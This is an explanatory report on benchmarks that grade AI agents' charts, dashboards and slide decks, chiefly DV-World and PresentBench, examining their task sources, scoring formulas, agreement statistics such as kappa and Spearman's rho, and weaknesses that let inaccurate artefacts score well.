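# Benchmarks for AI agents that produce charts, presentations, reports and web sites: what they measure and how they are validated

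## What these benchmarks test and why correctness is hard to define

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a method of scoring the answers, which researchers use to compare AI systems and track their progress. Many benchmarks for language models set questions with one right answer. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks and found that 81.3% scored at least some answers by exact matching, in which a program compares the model's answer with a stored one. Exact matching works for a sum or a multiple-choice question but not for a slide deck, because two good decks on the same subject may share almost no sentences.

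Several benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 nevertheless grade finished work of this kind. DV-World covers charts and dashboards, PresentBench covers slide decks, ResearchRubrics and DRBench Pro cover research reports, and Vision2Web and WebUIProof cover web sites. This report calls the finished work, whatever its form, an artefact. An agent is a language model that makes the artefact in steps, using tools such as a code runner, a browser or a file system. To make a chart, an agent might open a spreadsheet, write plotting code, run it, look at the picture and fix any mistakes.

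A model only produces output such as text. The software around it, called the harness, turns some of that text into actions and feeds the results back. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that testing an agent means testing the harness and the model together. For example, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research. A researcher then found that the grader rejected "96.12" where it expected "96.124991…", that some instructions were ambiguous, and that some tasks involved randomness that made exact reproduction impossible. After Anthropic fixed the bugs and used a less restrictive harness, the same model scored 95%. Anthropic made both changes together, so it is unclear from the scores how much each contributed.

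### A chart for the board

Suppose a manager types "chart our quarterly sales for the board". In a benchmark, that sentence is the request. The source material is what the agent works from, here a table with four rows. The environment is the computer the agent works on, with its programs and permissions. A grader, which may be a person, a program or another model, examines the artefact, here the finished chart, and its verdicts go into a score.

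Three agents respond to the request. The first returns a bar chart with plain grey bars, an axis that starts at zero and the title "Quarterly sales, $ million". The second returns a line chart with the title "Sales fell in Q3, then rose 47% in Q4". The third returns an area chart in the company's colours, with good type and a soft gradient, and it is by far the best-looking of the three. The table shows the company's sales figures, which are invented for this example, beside the values each chart plots, all in millions of dollars.

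| Quarter | Company's table | Bar chart | Line chart | Area chart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Q2 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| Q3 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 4.8 |
| Q4 | 5.6 | 5.6 | 5.6 | 5.6 |

An agent asked to chart a year of quarterly sales for a company's board could produce a bar chart or a line chart. The two look very different, but the board could use either. An area chart with one wrong digit would mislead the board if the error hid the year's only bad quarter and made sales appear to rise without a break.

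### Five ways of grading an artefact

The oldest approach is to measure how close the agent's output comes to a reference made in advance. If the reference is a bar chart, a correct line chart looks like a poor match. A bar chart with the wrong value for the third quarter could easily score higher, because it differs from the reference only in the height of one bar. Comparing the plotted numbers instead of the pictures solves this problem, but only for the parts of the artefact that have a single right value. It doesn't help grade a title, because no reference can list every good one.

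Deterministic checks are tests in ordinary code that give the same verdict every time. Code can open the chart file and confirm that it has four points, that they equal the four figures in the table, and that there is a title. Such a check catches the 4.8 immediately and uses very little computing power. Anthropic notes that these checks are brittle. One that looks for the words "Quarterly sales" fails the line chart, whose title is arguably better. Checks that are too loose pass work that should fail. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) found that faults in string matching inflated agents' performance on WebArena, a test of using web sites, by 5.2%. A chart with pale yellow labels that are hard to read on a white background would also pass all the checks above.

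With a rubric, the designers write a list of criteria for the task, and a model judge, usually a language model that can see images, decides whether the artefact meets each one. Criteria might include "The chart states its unit" and "a board member could grasp the main point quickly". Rubrics handle variety well, since the bar chart and the line chart can both pass. But the judge may misread a label, and it cannot detect that 4.8 is wrong if it sees only the picture and not the company's table. Adding up the criteria can also give an inaccurate chart a higher score than an accurate one. Suppose there are ten criteria of equal weight, with one on accuracy and three on appearance. The area chart fails only the accuracy criterion and scores 90%, while the bar chart fails two on appearance and scores 80%.

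In a pairwise comparison, a person or a model picks the better of two artefacts made for the same request, without needing a full list of criteria. People find this easier than giving marks out of ten, and their choices can reflect qualities that nobody thought to put in a rubric. But the result is only relative, so the winner may still be unusable. Having to choose between the bar chart and the line chart may also produce a preference where there is no real difference in quality. A judge who does not check the numbers will probably prefer the area chart.

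Some artefacts have to be used before anyone can tell whether they work. Suppose the agent delivers the sales chart as a web page with a menu for choosing the quarter. A screenshot shows the menu but not whether it works. A testing agent can open the page, pick the third quarter and read off the figure, but it may miss the menu or click in the wrong place, and then report a working feature as broken. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025) found in *WebDevJudge* that agents operating web pages often failed to confirm things the pages could do.

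Most designers mix methods. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (Gill, Ishmam and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind the KNOWS benchmark, describes the choice of method as a trade-off between richness, reliability and automation. For the sales chart, a sensible mixture would use code to check the four values and a model judge to assess the title and layout. Anthropic similarly advises using code where possible, model judges where necessary, and people to check the judges.

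### Three questions inside one score

Even a faultless grader needs criteria for correctness, and these could include at least three things: whether the artefact meets the stated requirements, whether its content is true, and whether it serves its audience.

| Chart | Stated requirements | Truth | Audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bar chart | Met | True | Adequate, though the board must spot the dip itself |
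| Line chart | Met | True | Good, since the title gives the news |
| Area chart | Met | False in Q3 | Attractive and misleading |

People leave obvious requirements out of their requests. A manager who asks for a chart of quarterly sales for the board, for example, may not say that the numbers have to be right. A rubric based strictly on the wording of the request can therefore omit the requirement that matters most.

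A single score merges the three answers. An agent that averages 80% may make dull charts that are always accurate, or attractive ones of which a fifth contain a false figure, and these are very different products for a board. There is a decent case for partial credit, because an agent that gets most of a long job right is more useful than one that fails at the start, and an all-or-nothing score treats them alike. But good design does not make up for a wrong sales figure, so benchmark designers can require an artefact to be accurate before anything else counts, or report the three answers separately.

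### Measuring agreement with people

When a program or a model does the grading, researchers usually test it on a sample that people have also graded. They report the agreement between the two sets of grades, called human agreement, using various statistics, and the same grader can look excellent on one and useless on another. For example, a person might examine 100 charts, pass 90 and fail the 10 that contain wrong numbers. A judge that passes all 100 without checking them agrees with the person on 90% of the charts but catches none of the faulty ones.

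Percentage agreement is the share of cases in which two graders give the same verdict. The lazy judge scores 90% despite missing every bad chart. The measure also does not correct for agreement by chance. In pairwise grading, it depends heavily on how ties are treated, and Li and colleagues got much higher figures when they excluded ties.

Cohen's kappa, written κ, corrects for luck:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

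Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if each grader gave verdicts at random but kept the same pass rate. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance. The person passes 90% of charts and the lazy judge passes 100%, so pₑ is 0.9 × 1.0 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. This equals the observed agreement, so κ is 0.

*Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* (Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix, 2025) gives a less extreme case. Two obstetricians sort 20 recordings of fetal heart rate into normal and abnormal, and they agree on 17, or 85%. One calls 30% of the recordings abnormal and the other 45%, so chance agreement is 52% and κ is 0.69. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), a comparison of 21 model judges, 85% agreement on a set of chatbot answers called MT-Bench corresponds to a lower κ, about 0.48, which implies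 chance agreement of around 71%. Across the 21 judges, percentage agreement exceeded κ by 38.6 points on average. That gap is a good reason not to read "85% agreement" as "right 85% of the time", although it does not measure the judges' error, because percentage agreement and κ are on different scales.

In its basic form, kappa treats small and large disagreements alike, and it does not show whether the judge is too strict or too lenient. It also depends on how common each verdict is, so two judges with the same accuracy can get different values on different sets of charts. Researchers often call values between 0.61 and 0.80 "substantial", but that label is a convention that is not based on evidence.

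Spearman rank correlation, written ρ, suits graders that give marks instead of verdicts. Each grader's marks become a ranking, and ρ runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. Without ties, the formula is:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of artefacts and d is the difference between an artefact's two ranks. If a judge and a person rank four charts and differ only in swapping two neighbours, Σd² is 2 and ρ is 0.8.

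ρ doesn't reflect how high or low the marks are overall. A judge that gives every chart two points fewer than a person does has a ρ of 1, even though the two never give the same mark. This matters when there is a pass mark, so *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, reports the average size of the errors and a κ for pass or fail alongside its correlations. It also matters whether researchers rank models or individual charts, because a judge can put five models in the right order by average mark and still get many individual charts wrong.

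Macro-F1 is useful when one verdict is rare. Take the verdict "fail". Precision is the share of the judge's fails that the person also failed, and recall is the share of the person's fails that the judge caught. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the plain average of each verdict's F1, so the 10 bad charts together count as much as the 90 good ones. The lazy judge has an F1 of 0.95 on "pass" and 0 on "fail", which gives a macro-F1 of 0.47.

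Macro F1 still changes with the share of bad charts in the sample, as *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (Opitz, 2024) shows, so values from two benchmarks are hard to compare. It also doesn't separate false alarms from misses. *Macro F1 and Macro F1* (Opitz and Burst, 2019) found that two formulas share the name. One averages the F1 scores for each verdict, while the other averages precision and recall over the verdicts before combining them. The results can differ by as much as 0.5 and can rank systems differently.

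### Agreement with which people?

All of these statistics use human judgments as the standard, but people disagree. A finance director and a graphic designer might well rate the three sales charts differently. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared one model judge with two panels that had rated the same 1,600 summaries. The judge's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with those of three experts, and at 0.03 to 0.07 with those of five crowdworkers. The crowdworkers' combined ratings were reliable, so they were not answering at random and apparently valued different qualities. An agreement figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing who the raters were.

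Researchers often treat the median of several people's ratings as the truth and measure how closely the judge matches it. Comparing that result with how closely individuals match each other makes the judge look better than it is, because the median is steadier than any one person's ratings. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) instead holds out each person in turn and measures how closely that person matches the median of the rest. On three sets of software-engineering ratings, the judges that earlier studies had reported as best all fell below this human baseline overall. Newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, did not consistently do better. The ratings covered code and short texts, so this result may not carry over to charts and slides, but the flaw in the comparison would still apply.

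A rater may see both yes and no as reasonable answers to a question such as "Is this chart clear enough for the board?" *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when raters must choose only one answer. In a test on toxic language in online comments, the usual validation method picked an LLM judge that performed 34% worse than the one picked by a method that allowed for several reasonable answers.

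### Validating the grader and validating the tasks

If a judge matches a suitable panel of people almost perfectly, the grader is valid, but the tasks may still not be worth grading. A benchmark of 1,000 requests to chart a clean table with four rows could be marked flawlessly and still show little about whether an agent could do the work of an analyst whose sales figures sit in six files that contradict each other.

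Zhu and colleagues draw a related distinction. A benchmark has outcome validity if a positive grade indicates success at the task, and task validity if an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the ability being tested. Of the ten popular agent benchmarks they assessed, seven had flaws in outcome validity and seven had flaws in task validity. On the airline tasks of τ-bench, which simulates customer service, an agent that returned nothing passed 38% of the time and beat an agent built on GPT-4o. It passed because some of the requests were impossible by design and the grader counted an empty response as a correct refusal.

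A task can be valid in this sense, requiring exactly the ability it is meant to test, and still be one that nobody would ever set. Human agreement, however high, doesn't measure whether tasks match people's needs either. Evidence for that has to come from elsewhere, starting with the task source, which may be real users, experts describing their own work, the benchmark's authors or a language model.

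The broader idea is construct validity, the degree to which a score reflects the ability it is said to measure. It comes from psychological testing, where nobody can measure a trait such as personality directly. Bean and colleagues list several aspects of it, including content validity (whether the tasks cover all the important parts of the ability) and ecological validity (whether the tasks resemble real settings). Validity depends on the claim made for a test as well as on the test itself. The thousand four-row charts would do badly on both aspects as a measure of skill at business reporting, but better as a measure only of plotting small tables.

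Of the 445 benchmarks in that review, 53.4% came with some evidence of construct validity, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Only 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models. The review covers papers only up to 2024, so its figures describe the practices that newer artefact benchmarks built on. Each newer benchmark needs to be checked separately.

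## DV-World: charts and dashboards

Several different charts can correctly answer the same request, so early chart benchmarks chose one right answer in advance. ChartMimic (2024) gave a model an image of a chart and asked for code to reproduce it. MatPlotBench (2024) gave a model data and a written request, and a model judge compared the result with a reference chart. Grading by resemblance suits copying tasks but is less informative about an analyst's work, which also includes revising old charts, repairing broken ones and finding out what a colleague means by "recent".

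Meng, Huang and colleagues tried to cover more of that work in *DV-World* (April 2026), a benchmark of 260 tasks in five families.

| Family | Tasks | What the agent has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Create | 50 | Add a chart to a spreadsheet |
| Repair | 50 | Fix a faulty spreadsheet chart after a user complains about it |
| Dashboard | 30 | Combine several charts and tables into one view |
| Adapt | 80 | Rework an existing chart for new data and requirements, in one of five charting languages |
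| Clarify | 50 | Ask a simulated user what a vague request means, then draw the chart |

The spreadsheet tasks require native charts, which stay linked to the cells they plot. If somebody corrects a sales figure, a native chart updates, but a pasted image of the chart does not.

### From forum threads to tasks

Eighteen visualisation specialists collected more than 800 problem threads from communities such as ExcelForum, a help forum for spreadsheet users, and Kaggle, a site where people share datasets. This is a better start than asking a language model to invent requests, but the specialists changed the material considerably before agents received it.

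DV-World keeps the merged cells and irregular layouts that account for much of the difficulty of real spreadsheets. It replaces names with generic ones and alters the numbers while preserving their distributions. These changes protect privacy and make it harder for a model to recall a published answer. But altering the numbers can also break the arithmetic between columns, which analysts use to notice mistakes. For example, each column can keep its distribution while revenue no longer equals price times quantity. For the create and dashboard tasks, five experts also rewrote the users' questions in a standard form, so the agent reads a tidier request than the original forum post.

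For the repair tasks, experts broke working charts, for example by swapping rows and columns or locking an axis at the wrong maximum. They chose realistic types of fault by studying forum complaints, though the individual cases are artificial. Because each chart worked before it was broken, the right answer is known. But a real broken workbook may contain several unrelated faults, or a chart that never worked, and its owner may be wrong about the cause.

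The adapt tasks start from complex figures in other open benchmarks and draw little on the forums. The specialists cut a single panel out of each figure, then altered the data or renamed columns. They chose the requested edits from a list of typical operations.

The clarify tasks are the most artificial. A language model removed details from clear requests, leaving an average of 3.17 ambiguities per task. One task asks for "high-elevation" airports, which its hidden specification defines as those at or above the 90th percentile. Real users are often vague because they haven't decided what they want, and few have an exact cutoff in mind. An agent that does well on these tasks is good at recovering a hidden specification, which is useful but easier than helping a user decide what they want.

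All of these DV-World tasks also give the agent its data, so they don't test whether it can find the right data. Suleymanli, Lageweg and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs ready to help non-expert users to make charts*, tested eight models on 25 questions about Dutch official statistics and found that locating and processing the right data was the biggest difficulty. Their search tool ranked the correct table first for only 36% of the questions.

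### How a new chart gets its score

For a create task, code first checks that there is a chart, that it refers to cells instead of typed-in values, and that it doesn't cover the data. The chart then gets two scores. One comes from a rubric that experts wrote for the task, spending about six hours on each. A model judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, marks every criterion as met or not met, and it sees the chart's underlying values as well as the picture. The other score, called table coverage, comes from ordinary code that compares the agent's table with a reference table. The formula is:

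overall = w × rubric + (1 − w) × table coverage

where w is 0.5. Rubric points fall into three groups: reliability (40% of the points on average), appropriateness (32%) and aesthetics (28%). Gemini 3 Pro, running in a spreadsheet harness called SheetCopilot, scored 33.76, 34.40 and 24.31 on these, with table coverage of 38.78. So:

rubric = 0.40 × 33.76 + 0.32 × 34.40 + 0.28 × 24.31 = 31.32

overall = 0.5 × 31.32 + 0.5 × 38.78 = 35.05

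That matches the published figure exactly. For some other rows, the same sum differs from the published figure by up to a point, probably because the weights are averages and each task's rubric divides its points differently.

Meng and colleagues describe the table matching in two incompatible ways, with a numerical tolerance in the main text and as exact text matching in an appendix. Under exact matching, a harmless rounding difference could count as an error, as happened with Claude Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench.

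A more serious problem is that the code ignores the order of values within each column, so that an agent can list rows in any order. Suppose an agent swapped the last two figures in the quarterly sales from the previous section, giving 5.6 for Q3 and 3.8 for Q4. Table coverage would still be 100% because each column holds the same values, but the chart would show sales falling from Q3 to Q4 instead of rising. The formula also divides by the number of filled cells in the agent's table, not in the reference, so a table that left out Q3 would get 100% too. A rubric can catch both mistakes, but only if its author included a suitable criterion.

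Adapt tasks use the same formula with a fixed list of 16 criteria, and here the judge compares the agent's chart with a reference picture. Twelve of the criteria concern style and layout, including fonts, gridlines and shadows. This is close to what ChartMimic did. It's defensible when the user has asked to keep the look of an existing chart, but DV-World has only partly moved away from grading by resemblance.

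### Repairs and simulated users

Repairs either pass or fail. Code compares the broken chart with the original and lists the properties that differ, such as the range of an axis or the cells that a series plots. To pass, the agent must bring every listed property to at least 95% similarity with the original.

This rule can reject reasonable repairs. In one task, a user complains that the profit line looks flat although the profits are changing. An agent could rescale the axis or give profit its own axis, and either might satisfy the user, but only a repair close to the original passes. The rule also pays little attention to properties that were already correct. Meng and colleagues add some basic checks for side effects, which are needed because they found that some agents cut off part of the data or duplicated elements while making a repair.

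In the clarify tasks, GPT-5-mini plays the user. A gatekeeper prompt refuses any question that asks for code, column names or the answer itself. If the question is acceptable, a second prompt answers it from a hidden document that sets out what the user wants and how to react to mistakes. The final score is the rubric score multiplied by an interaction success rate:

rate = (1 − λ) + λ × (answered − refused) / (asked + 1)

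The published scores use λ = 0.5. An agent that asks nothing gets a rate of 0.5, so even a perfect chart cannot score above 50%. The rate is 0.875 after three answered questions and 0.95 after nine. Meng and colleagues intend the rate to discourage redundant questions, but as written it rises with every question the simulated user answers.

The simulated user was faithful to the hidden intent in 88.67% of 150 audited conversations. The choice of model for the simulated user also affects the scores. Of the nine models tested in the role, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini helped agents most, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 behaved more like difficult clients.

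At least one rubric contradicts the agent's instructions. The instructions for clarify tasks forbid the agent to display a figure, because doing so would crash the environment. An agent that follows this instruction cannot earn one of the airport rubric's 22 points, which goes to a script that "both displays the figure and saves a high-DPI file".

### Results

The table shows the best result in each family with DV-World's own harness, beside the human baseline.

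| Family | Best agent | Score (%) | People (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create | Gemini 3 Pro | 36.07 | 80.81 |
| Repair | Gemini 3 Pro | 48.00 | 88.00 |
| Dashboard | GLM-4.7 | 38.03 | 87.34 |
| Adapt | Gemini 3 Pro | 51.44 | 82.11 to 88.46, depending on language |
| Clarify | Grok-4 | 40.43 | 79.60 |

Newer models have since replaced all of these, so the scores show how agents performed in early 2026. Small differences between agents mean little, because a repair rate of 48% is 24 tasks out of 50, and Kimi K2 Thinking, at 46%, fixed one fewer.

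Switching from SheetCopilot to DV-World's harness raised combined spreadsheet scores only slightly, from 38.01 to 40.48 for Gemini 3 Pro and from 33.54 to 37.24 for GPT-5.2. Individual tools could matter more. Without the tool for looking at images, Gemini 3 Pro lost 7.69 points on adapt tasks in D3.js, which gives fine control over each graphical element, but only 0.03 points in Vega-Lite, which works from a compact description of the chart.

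Ten people set the human baseline by completing 50 sampled tasks. They could use search engines and AI assistants, so the baseline is for people with AI help. They marked each other's work anonymously, whereas Gemini 2.5 Flash marked the agents' work, and they may have been more generous. I would be surprised if that explained a gap of 30 to 50 points, but the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

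### How well the judge agrees with people

Meng and colleagues tested the judge on 210 tasks, the same number as in the four families it grades, with more than 3,000 rubric items. On single items, weighted κ was 0.903 between two people and 0.821 between the judge and people, which is strong agreement. Weighted κ corrects for chance agreement and penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

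For whole tasks, DV-World used the intraclass correlation, which, unlike Spearman's ρ, falls if one grader is consistently more generous than another. It was 0.932 between people and 0.850 between the judge and people. Both figures are probably too high, because half of each score in the create and adapt tasks (130 of the 210) is table coverage, which code computes identically whoever marks the rubric.

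The judge also ranked the agents in the same order as people did, but there were only five agents, and most of their scores were far apart. The closest two, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1, differed by 0.31 points, and their order reversed when GPT-4o was the judge.

High agreement on rubric items also doesn't show that the rubric is good, because the people and the judge were marking the same list. For example, the rubric for a dashboard on New York house prices requires error bars showing 95% confidence intervals, which the user didn't ask for. Agreement that the error bars are missing doesn't show that the dashboard is worse without them.

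### Can a chart with wrong values score well?

Meng and colleagues give the rubric and the table equal weight, arguing that a usable chart needs both visual quality and accurate data. If a chart needs both, averaging the two scores is odd, because a high score on one makes up for a low score on the other.

The attractive area chart from the previous section, which has one false figure, scored 90% on the rubric. Seven of the eight cells in its table are right, so its overall score is 88.75%. The plain but accurate bar chart scored 80% on the rubric and has a perfect table, which gives it 90% overall. Table matching puts the accurate chart only slightly ahead, and with w at 0.6 the false chart would win by 89% to 88%. At either weight, a chart that misleads the board scores high enough to look like good work.

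A worse case is possible under one of DV-World's own rubrics, for a task that involves plotting average medical expenses against average age for smokers and non-smokers. An agent that gets every average expense wrong and everything else right would fail the criterion on expenses and four spot checks, but keep 15 of the 20 rubric points. If its table has five columns and only the expense column is wrong, table coverage is 80%. The overall score would then be 77.5%, which is more than twice the best agent's average on create tasks and close to the human baseline.

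In one published failure, an agent had to plot countries' total Olympic medals against their GDP, but it plotted counts of silver and bronze medals under the wrong labels. The chart still received 38.46%, which equals 5 points out of 13, so it is probably the rubric score alone.

Averaging can also reward the opposite failure. GLM-4.7 had table coverage of 32.34 on create tasks but scored below 8 on all three parts of the rubric. Table coverage contributed 84% of its overall score of 19.16. Varying w between 0.4 and 0.6 left most models' ranks unchanged, though GLM-4.7 moved between seventh and ninth. This stability suggests that the order of the agents is reliable, but it doesn't show that a chart scoring 77% is usable.

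Dashboard scores provide even less protection against incorrect values, because they include no table matching. Accuracy makes up 25% of the average dashboard rubric. In the rubric for the house-price dashboard, only one of 28 points depends on whether the numeric labels match the computed values.

Equal weighting gives accuracy too little importance in a chart that someone will rely on. DV-World already gives no partial credit for repairs, and it could also fail any new chart with a materially wrong value while still publishing the average separately.

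### Scoring the data separately

*DEEPCHART* (Tang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) scores accuracy and appearance separately. Its benchmark, DeepChart, has 1,482 tasks in which a model must find data in scientific papers, company filings or market reports, calculate the values the chart needs, and draw the chart. The model saves both the data it found and the results it calculated, and code compares each set with values that experts prepared. A model judge answers yes-or-no questions about the finished chart.

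On the market reports, which averaged 218 pages, the eight models had a mean visual score of 0.447. Their mean F1 was 0.149 for the source figures and 0.276 for the calculated ones. Gemini 3 Pro had the best visual score, 0.743, and its F1 was 0.197 for the source figures and 0.453 for the calculated ones. The models were evidently much better at producing a plausible chart than at documenting the correct numbers behind it.

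The gap doesn't measure what share of the good-looking charts were false, though, because the scores measure different things. F1 falls when a model omits values as well as when it gets them wrong, and the reference data for these reports averaged 622 entries per task. Models also scored higher on calculated values than on the source figures that supposedly produced them, possibly because some models saved fewer supporting figures than the experts did. Like DV-World's table matching, the data scores ignore labels, so the right values attached to the wrong companies would still count as correct.

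DeepChart's visual judge matched people's answers 94.1% of the time (κ = 0.852) across 180 charts and 2,339 questions, but this agreement doesn't show that the judge can tell whether a chart's data are accurate. Tang and colleagues told the model that wrote the questions about data to avoid exact values, and neither the judge nor the people saw the source documents, so they could agree perfectly about a chart whose numbers were all wrong. The agreement may also depend on the choice of judge, since κ between this judge and three other models was only 0.42 to 0.47.

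*SciVisAgentBench* (Ai, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses code to check some of what agents produce, a kind of check that the other two benchmarks lack for new charts. In its 108 tasks, agents use specialist software to produce scientific images, such as those of molecules, fluid flows and medical scans. Where the software exposes its settings, code can read them and confirm, for instance, that the agent drew a surface at the required threshold. If the answer is a set of points in space, code pairs them with the correct points and measures how well they match. The team also tried comparing the agents' scripts with reference scripts, but stopped because working and broken scripts often got similar scores.

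These checks depend on each task having one right answer. Experts specified details such as the camera angle and colour mapping, and other researchers then carried out each task to look for different but equally reasonable results. If they found any, Ai and colleagues tightened the instructions or discarded the task. This made the checks more reliable but excluded the open-ended requests that make up much of an analyst's work. Even with these restrictions, the 12 experts who rated the quality of the agents' images reached a Krippendorff's α of only 0.669 (a measure of agreement that, like κ, corrects for chance).

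## PresentBench: slide decks

A slide deck has no single correct version to check it against, unlike a chart, whose values code can compare with a table. Someone who turns a 34-page paper into 20 slides has to leave most of it out, and two good presenters will leave out different things. *PresentBench* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, March 2026) therefore gives the agent detailed instructions on what to include, then checks the deck against a long list of yes-or-no questions.

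### Real documents and very long requests

PresentBench has 238 tasks: 91 from academia, 60 from education, 41 from economics, 30 based on talks and 16 from advertising. The source material includes conference papers, textbook chapters, company earnings releases, presidential speeches and BMW brochures. The team favoured documents that people had already turned into slides, which is decent evidence that the tasks reflect a real need. But by my count of the sources, 111 of the tasks concern computer science, so the overall score is a weaker guide to how well an agent makes other kinds of slides, such as sales presentations.

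The agent gets an average of 34 pages of material and doesn't have to find anything itself, unlike in the slide tasks of KNOWS, which involve web research.

PresentBench pairs real documents with requests written for the benchmark. The requests average 2,300 tokens (the word fragments that models read), far more than most people would type. One is for 21 to 35 lecture slides on a textbook chapter about data storage. It lists ten sections in order and requires at least seven slides with quantitative content and all references in the bottom-left corner. It also calls for a narrative "starting from early space exploration to recent developments", which is unrelated to data storage and presumably left over from another task.

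Long requests make grading easier because they leave less room for dispute about what belongs in the deck. They also specify much of what a presenter would normally decide. An agent that does well on the textbook task can follow detailed instructions, but it may be poor at deciding what a class of undergraduates needs to know.

### The checklists

Tasks have an average of 54.1 fixed questions across four dimensions, plus a fifth dimension with one question for every slide. The examples below come from the data storage task, and some are shortened.

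| Dimension | Average number of items | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentals | 13.0 | "Are all words spelled correctly?" |
| Visual design and layout | 17.0 | Does every slide have six bullet points or fewer? |
| Completeness | 12.6 | "Is Hexadecimal Notation introduced as a shorthand for bit patterns?" |
| Correctness | 11.5 | Does the deck give the right output rules for XOR gates? |
| Fidelity | One per slide | Can every statement and number on this slide be traced to the source? |

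Correctness covers only what the request required, and a missing item counts as incorrect. Fidelity covers everything the agent put on the slides. Chen and colleagues compare correctness to recall and fidelity to precision.

The judge, Gemini 3 Flash, answers each question in a separate call. Chen and colleagues instruct it to answer "no" if the deck meets a requirement only partly. Many items combine several requirements, although the paper calls them atomic, and this rule is reasonable only for items that test one thing. One completeness item asks for three kinds of storage device and the definitions of four measures of disk performance, so a deck that omits one definition scores zero on it, as does a deck that never mentions storage.

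Some items in the correctness score also test whether the agent followed instructions. One requires the textbook's method for negating a binary number and rejects "invert and add 1", which is equally valid. Failing the deck is fair because the request specified the textbook's method.

### From answers to a score

A dimension's score is the share of its items that the deck meets, and the deck's score is the plain average of the five dimensions. For NotebookLM, Google's tool for working with documents:

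(81.0 + 62.8 + 67.8 + 56.0 + 45.1) / 5 = 62.5

Each dimension is worth 20 points, however many items it contains. With 13 fundamentals items, each is worth about 1.5 points, and a single misspelled word fails the spelling item. In a 21-slide deck, each fidelity item is worth 0.95 points. A spelling mistake therefore loses more points than an invented statistic, unless a correctness item also covers the statistic. DV-World's averaging had the same weakness, but it's harder to notice here because there are so many items.

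### Results

Chen and colleagues tested seven commercial products and one open-source system, PPTAgent, with their default settings.

| System | Total | Fundamentals | Visual | Completeness | Correctness | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NotebookLM | 62.5 | 81.0 | 62.8 | 67.8 | 56.0 | 45.1 |
| Manus 1.6 | 57.8 | 80.1 | 53.7 | 63.6 | 46.2 | 45.4 |
| Tiangong | 54.7 | 77.7 | 47.2 | 68.8 | 45.7 | 34.3 |
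| Zhipu | 53.6 | 73.3 | 40.6 | 63.0 | 47.1 | 44.1 |
| PPTAgent v2 | 50.2 | 79.8 | 44.4 | 60.2 | 37.9 | 28.8 |
| Gamma | 49.2 | 66.9 | 22.6 | 54.3 | 47.7 | 54.1 |
| Doubao | 48.0 | 71.8 | 40.7 | 58.2 | 34.7 | 34.8 |
| Qwen | 35.9 | 53.1 | 21.9 | 29.7 | 29.9 | 44.6 |

These are products from early 2026, and the leaderboard in the *PresentBench* dataset still listed the same eight in July.

On average, the eight systems scored about as low on fidelity (41.4) as on visual design (41.7), which Chen and colleagues call a primary bottleneck. Correctness was slightly higher, at 43.2. Fidelity was the lowest score for the two best systems. On average, more than half of NotebookLM's slides contained something the judge could not trace to the source.

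That is less alarming than it sounds, because a slide fails if it contains a single discrepancy. In one published case, a slide put the number of models evaluated at 21, but the judge counted 19 in the paper's table. Comparisons between dimensions are also rough, since a low score may reflect stricter questions. Fidelity scores can also make decks with little content look better than they are. Qwen met only 29.7% of the completeness items but came close to NotebookLM on fidelity.

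NotebookLM and the judge, Gemini, are both Google products, and a judge from another company might not put NotebookLM so far ahead. *ReDeck* (2026), a paper on a slide-making agent, leaves PresentBench out of its main results because of "known judge cross-model drift", meaning that scores shift when the judge changes.

### How closely do the rankings match people's?

To test the scores, Chen and colleagues took 24 tasks and asked people to rank the decks that five of the systems had made for each one. They then ranked the same decks automatically and calculated Spearman's ρ for each task. The averages were:

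| Method | Average ρ with people |
|---|---|
| PresentBench | 0.532 |
| PPTAgent's evaluator | 0.303 |
| A model asked to rank the five decks directly | 0.258 |
| People | 0.664 |

With five decks, the formula for ρ simplifies to 1 − Σd²/20. In the next table, one person ranks the decks A, B, C, D, E, and ρ falls as a second person's ranking moves away from that order.

| Second ranking | Change | Σd² | ρ |
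|---|---|---|---|
| B, A, C, D, E | One adjacent swap | 2 | 0.9 |
| B, C, A, D, E | The favourite drops to third | 6 | 0.7 |
| C, B, A, E, D | First and third swap, and so do the last two | 10 | 0.5 |
| E, B, C, D, A | Best and worst swap | 32 | −0.6 |

The human figure of 0.664 is roughly what you would get if one person's favourite deck were another's third choice. PresentBench's 0.532 is close to the row where the first and third decks trade places and so do the last two. That's clearly better than the chance average of 0, and better than the two rival methods.

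However, the sample is small, and the paper gives no confidence intervals. If the best and worst decks swapped places in one of the 24 tasks, the average could move by 0.067. PresentBench would still lead its rivals after several such changes, but its exact gap from the human figure is uncertain.

### Is 0.664 a ceiling?

An automatic method can score above 0.664, the human figure that Chen and colleagues treat as an upper bound. When they drop the fidelity dimension, PresentBench's correlation with people rises to 0.673. That lead is equivalent to only about two adjacent swaps in the whole study, so it doesn't show that the judge is better than a person.

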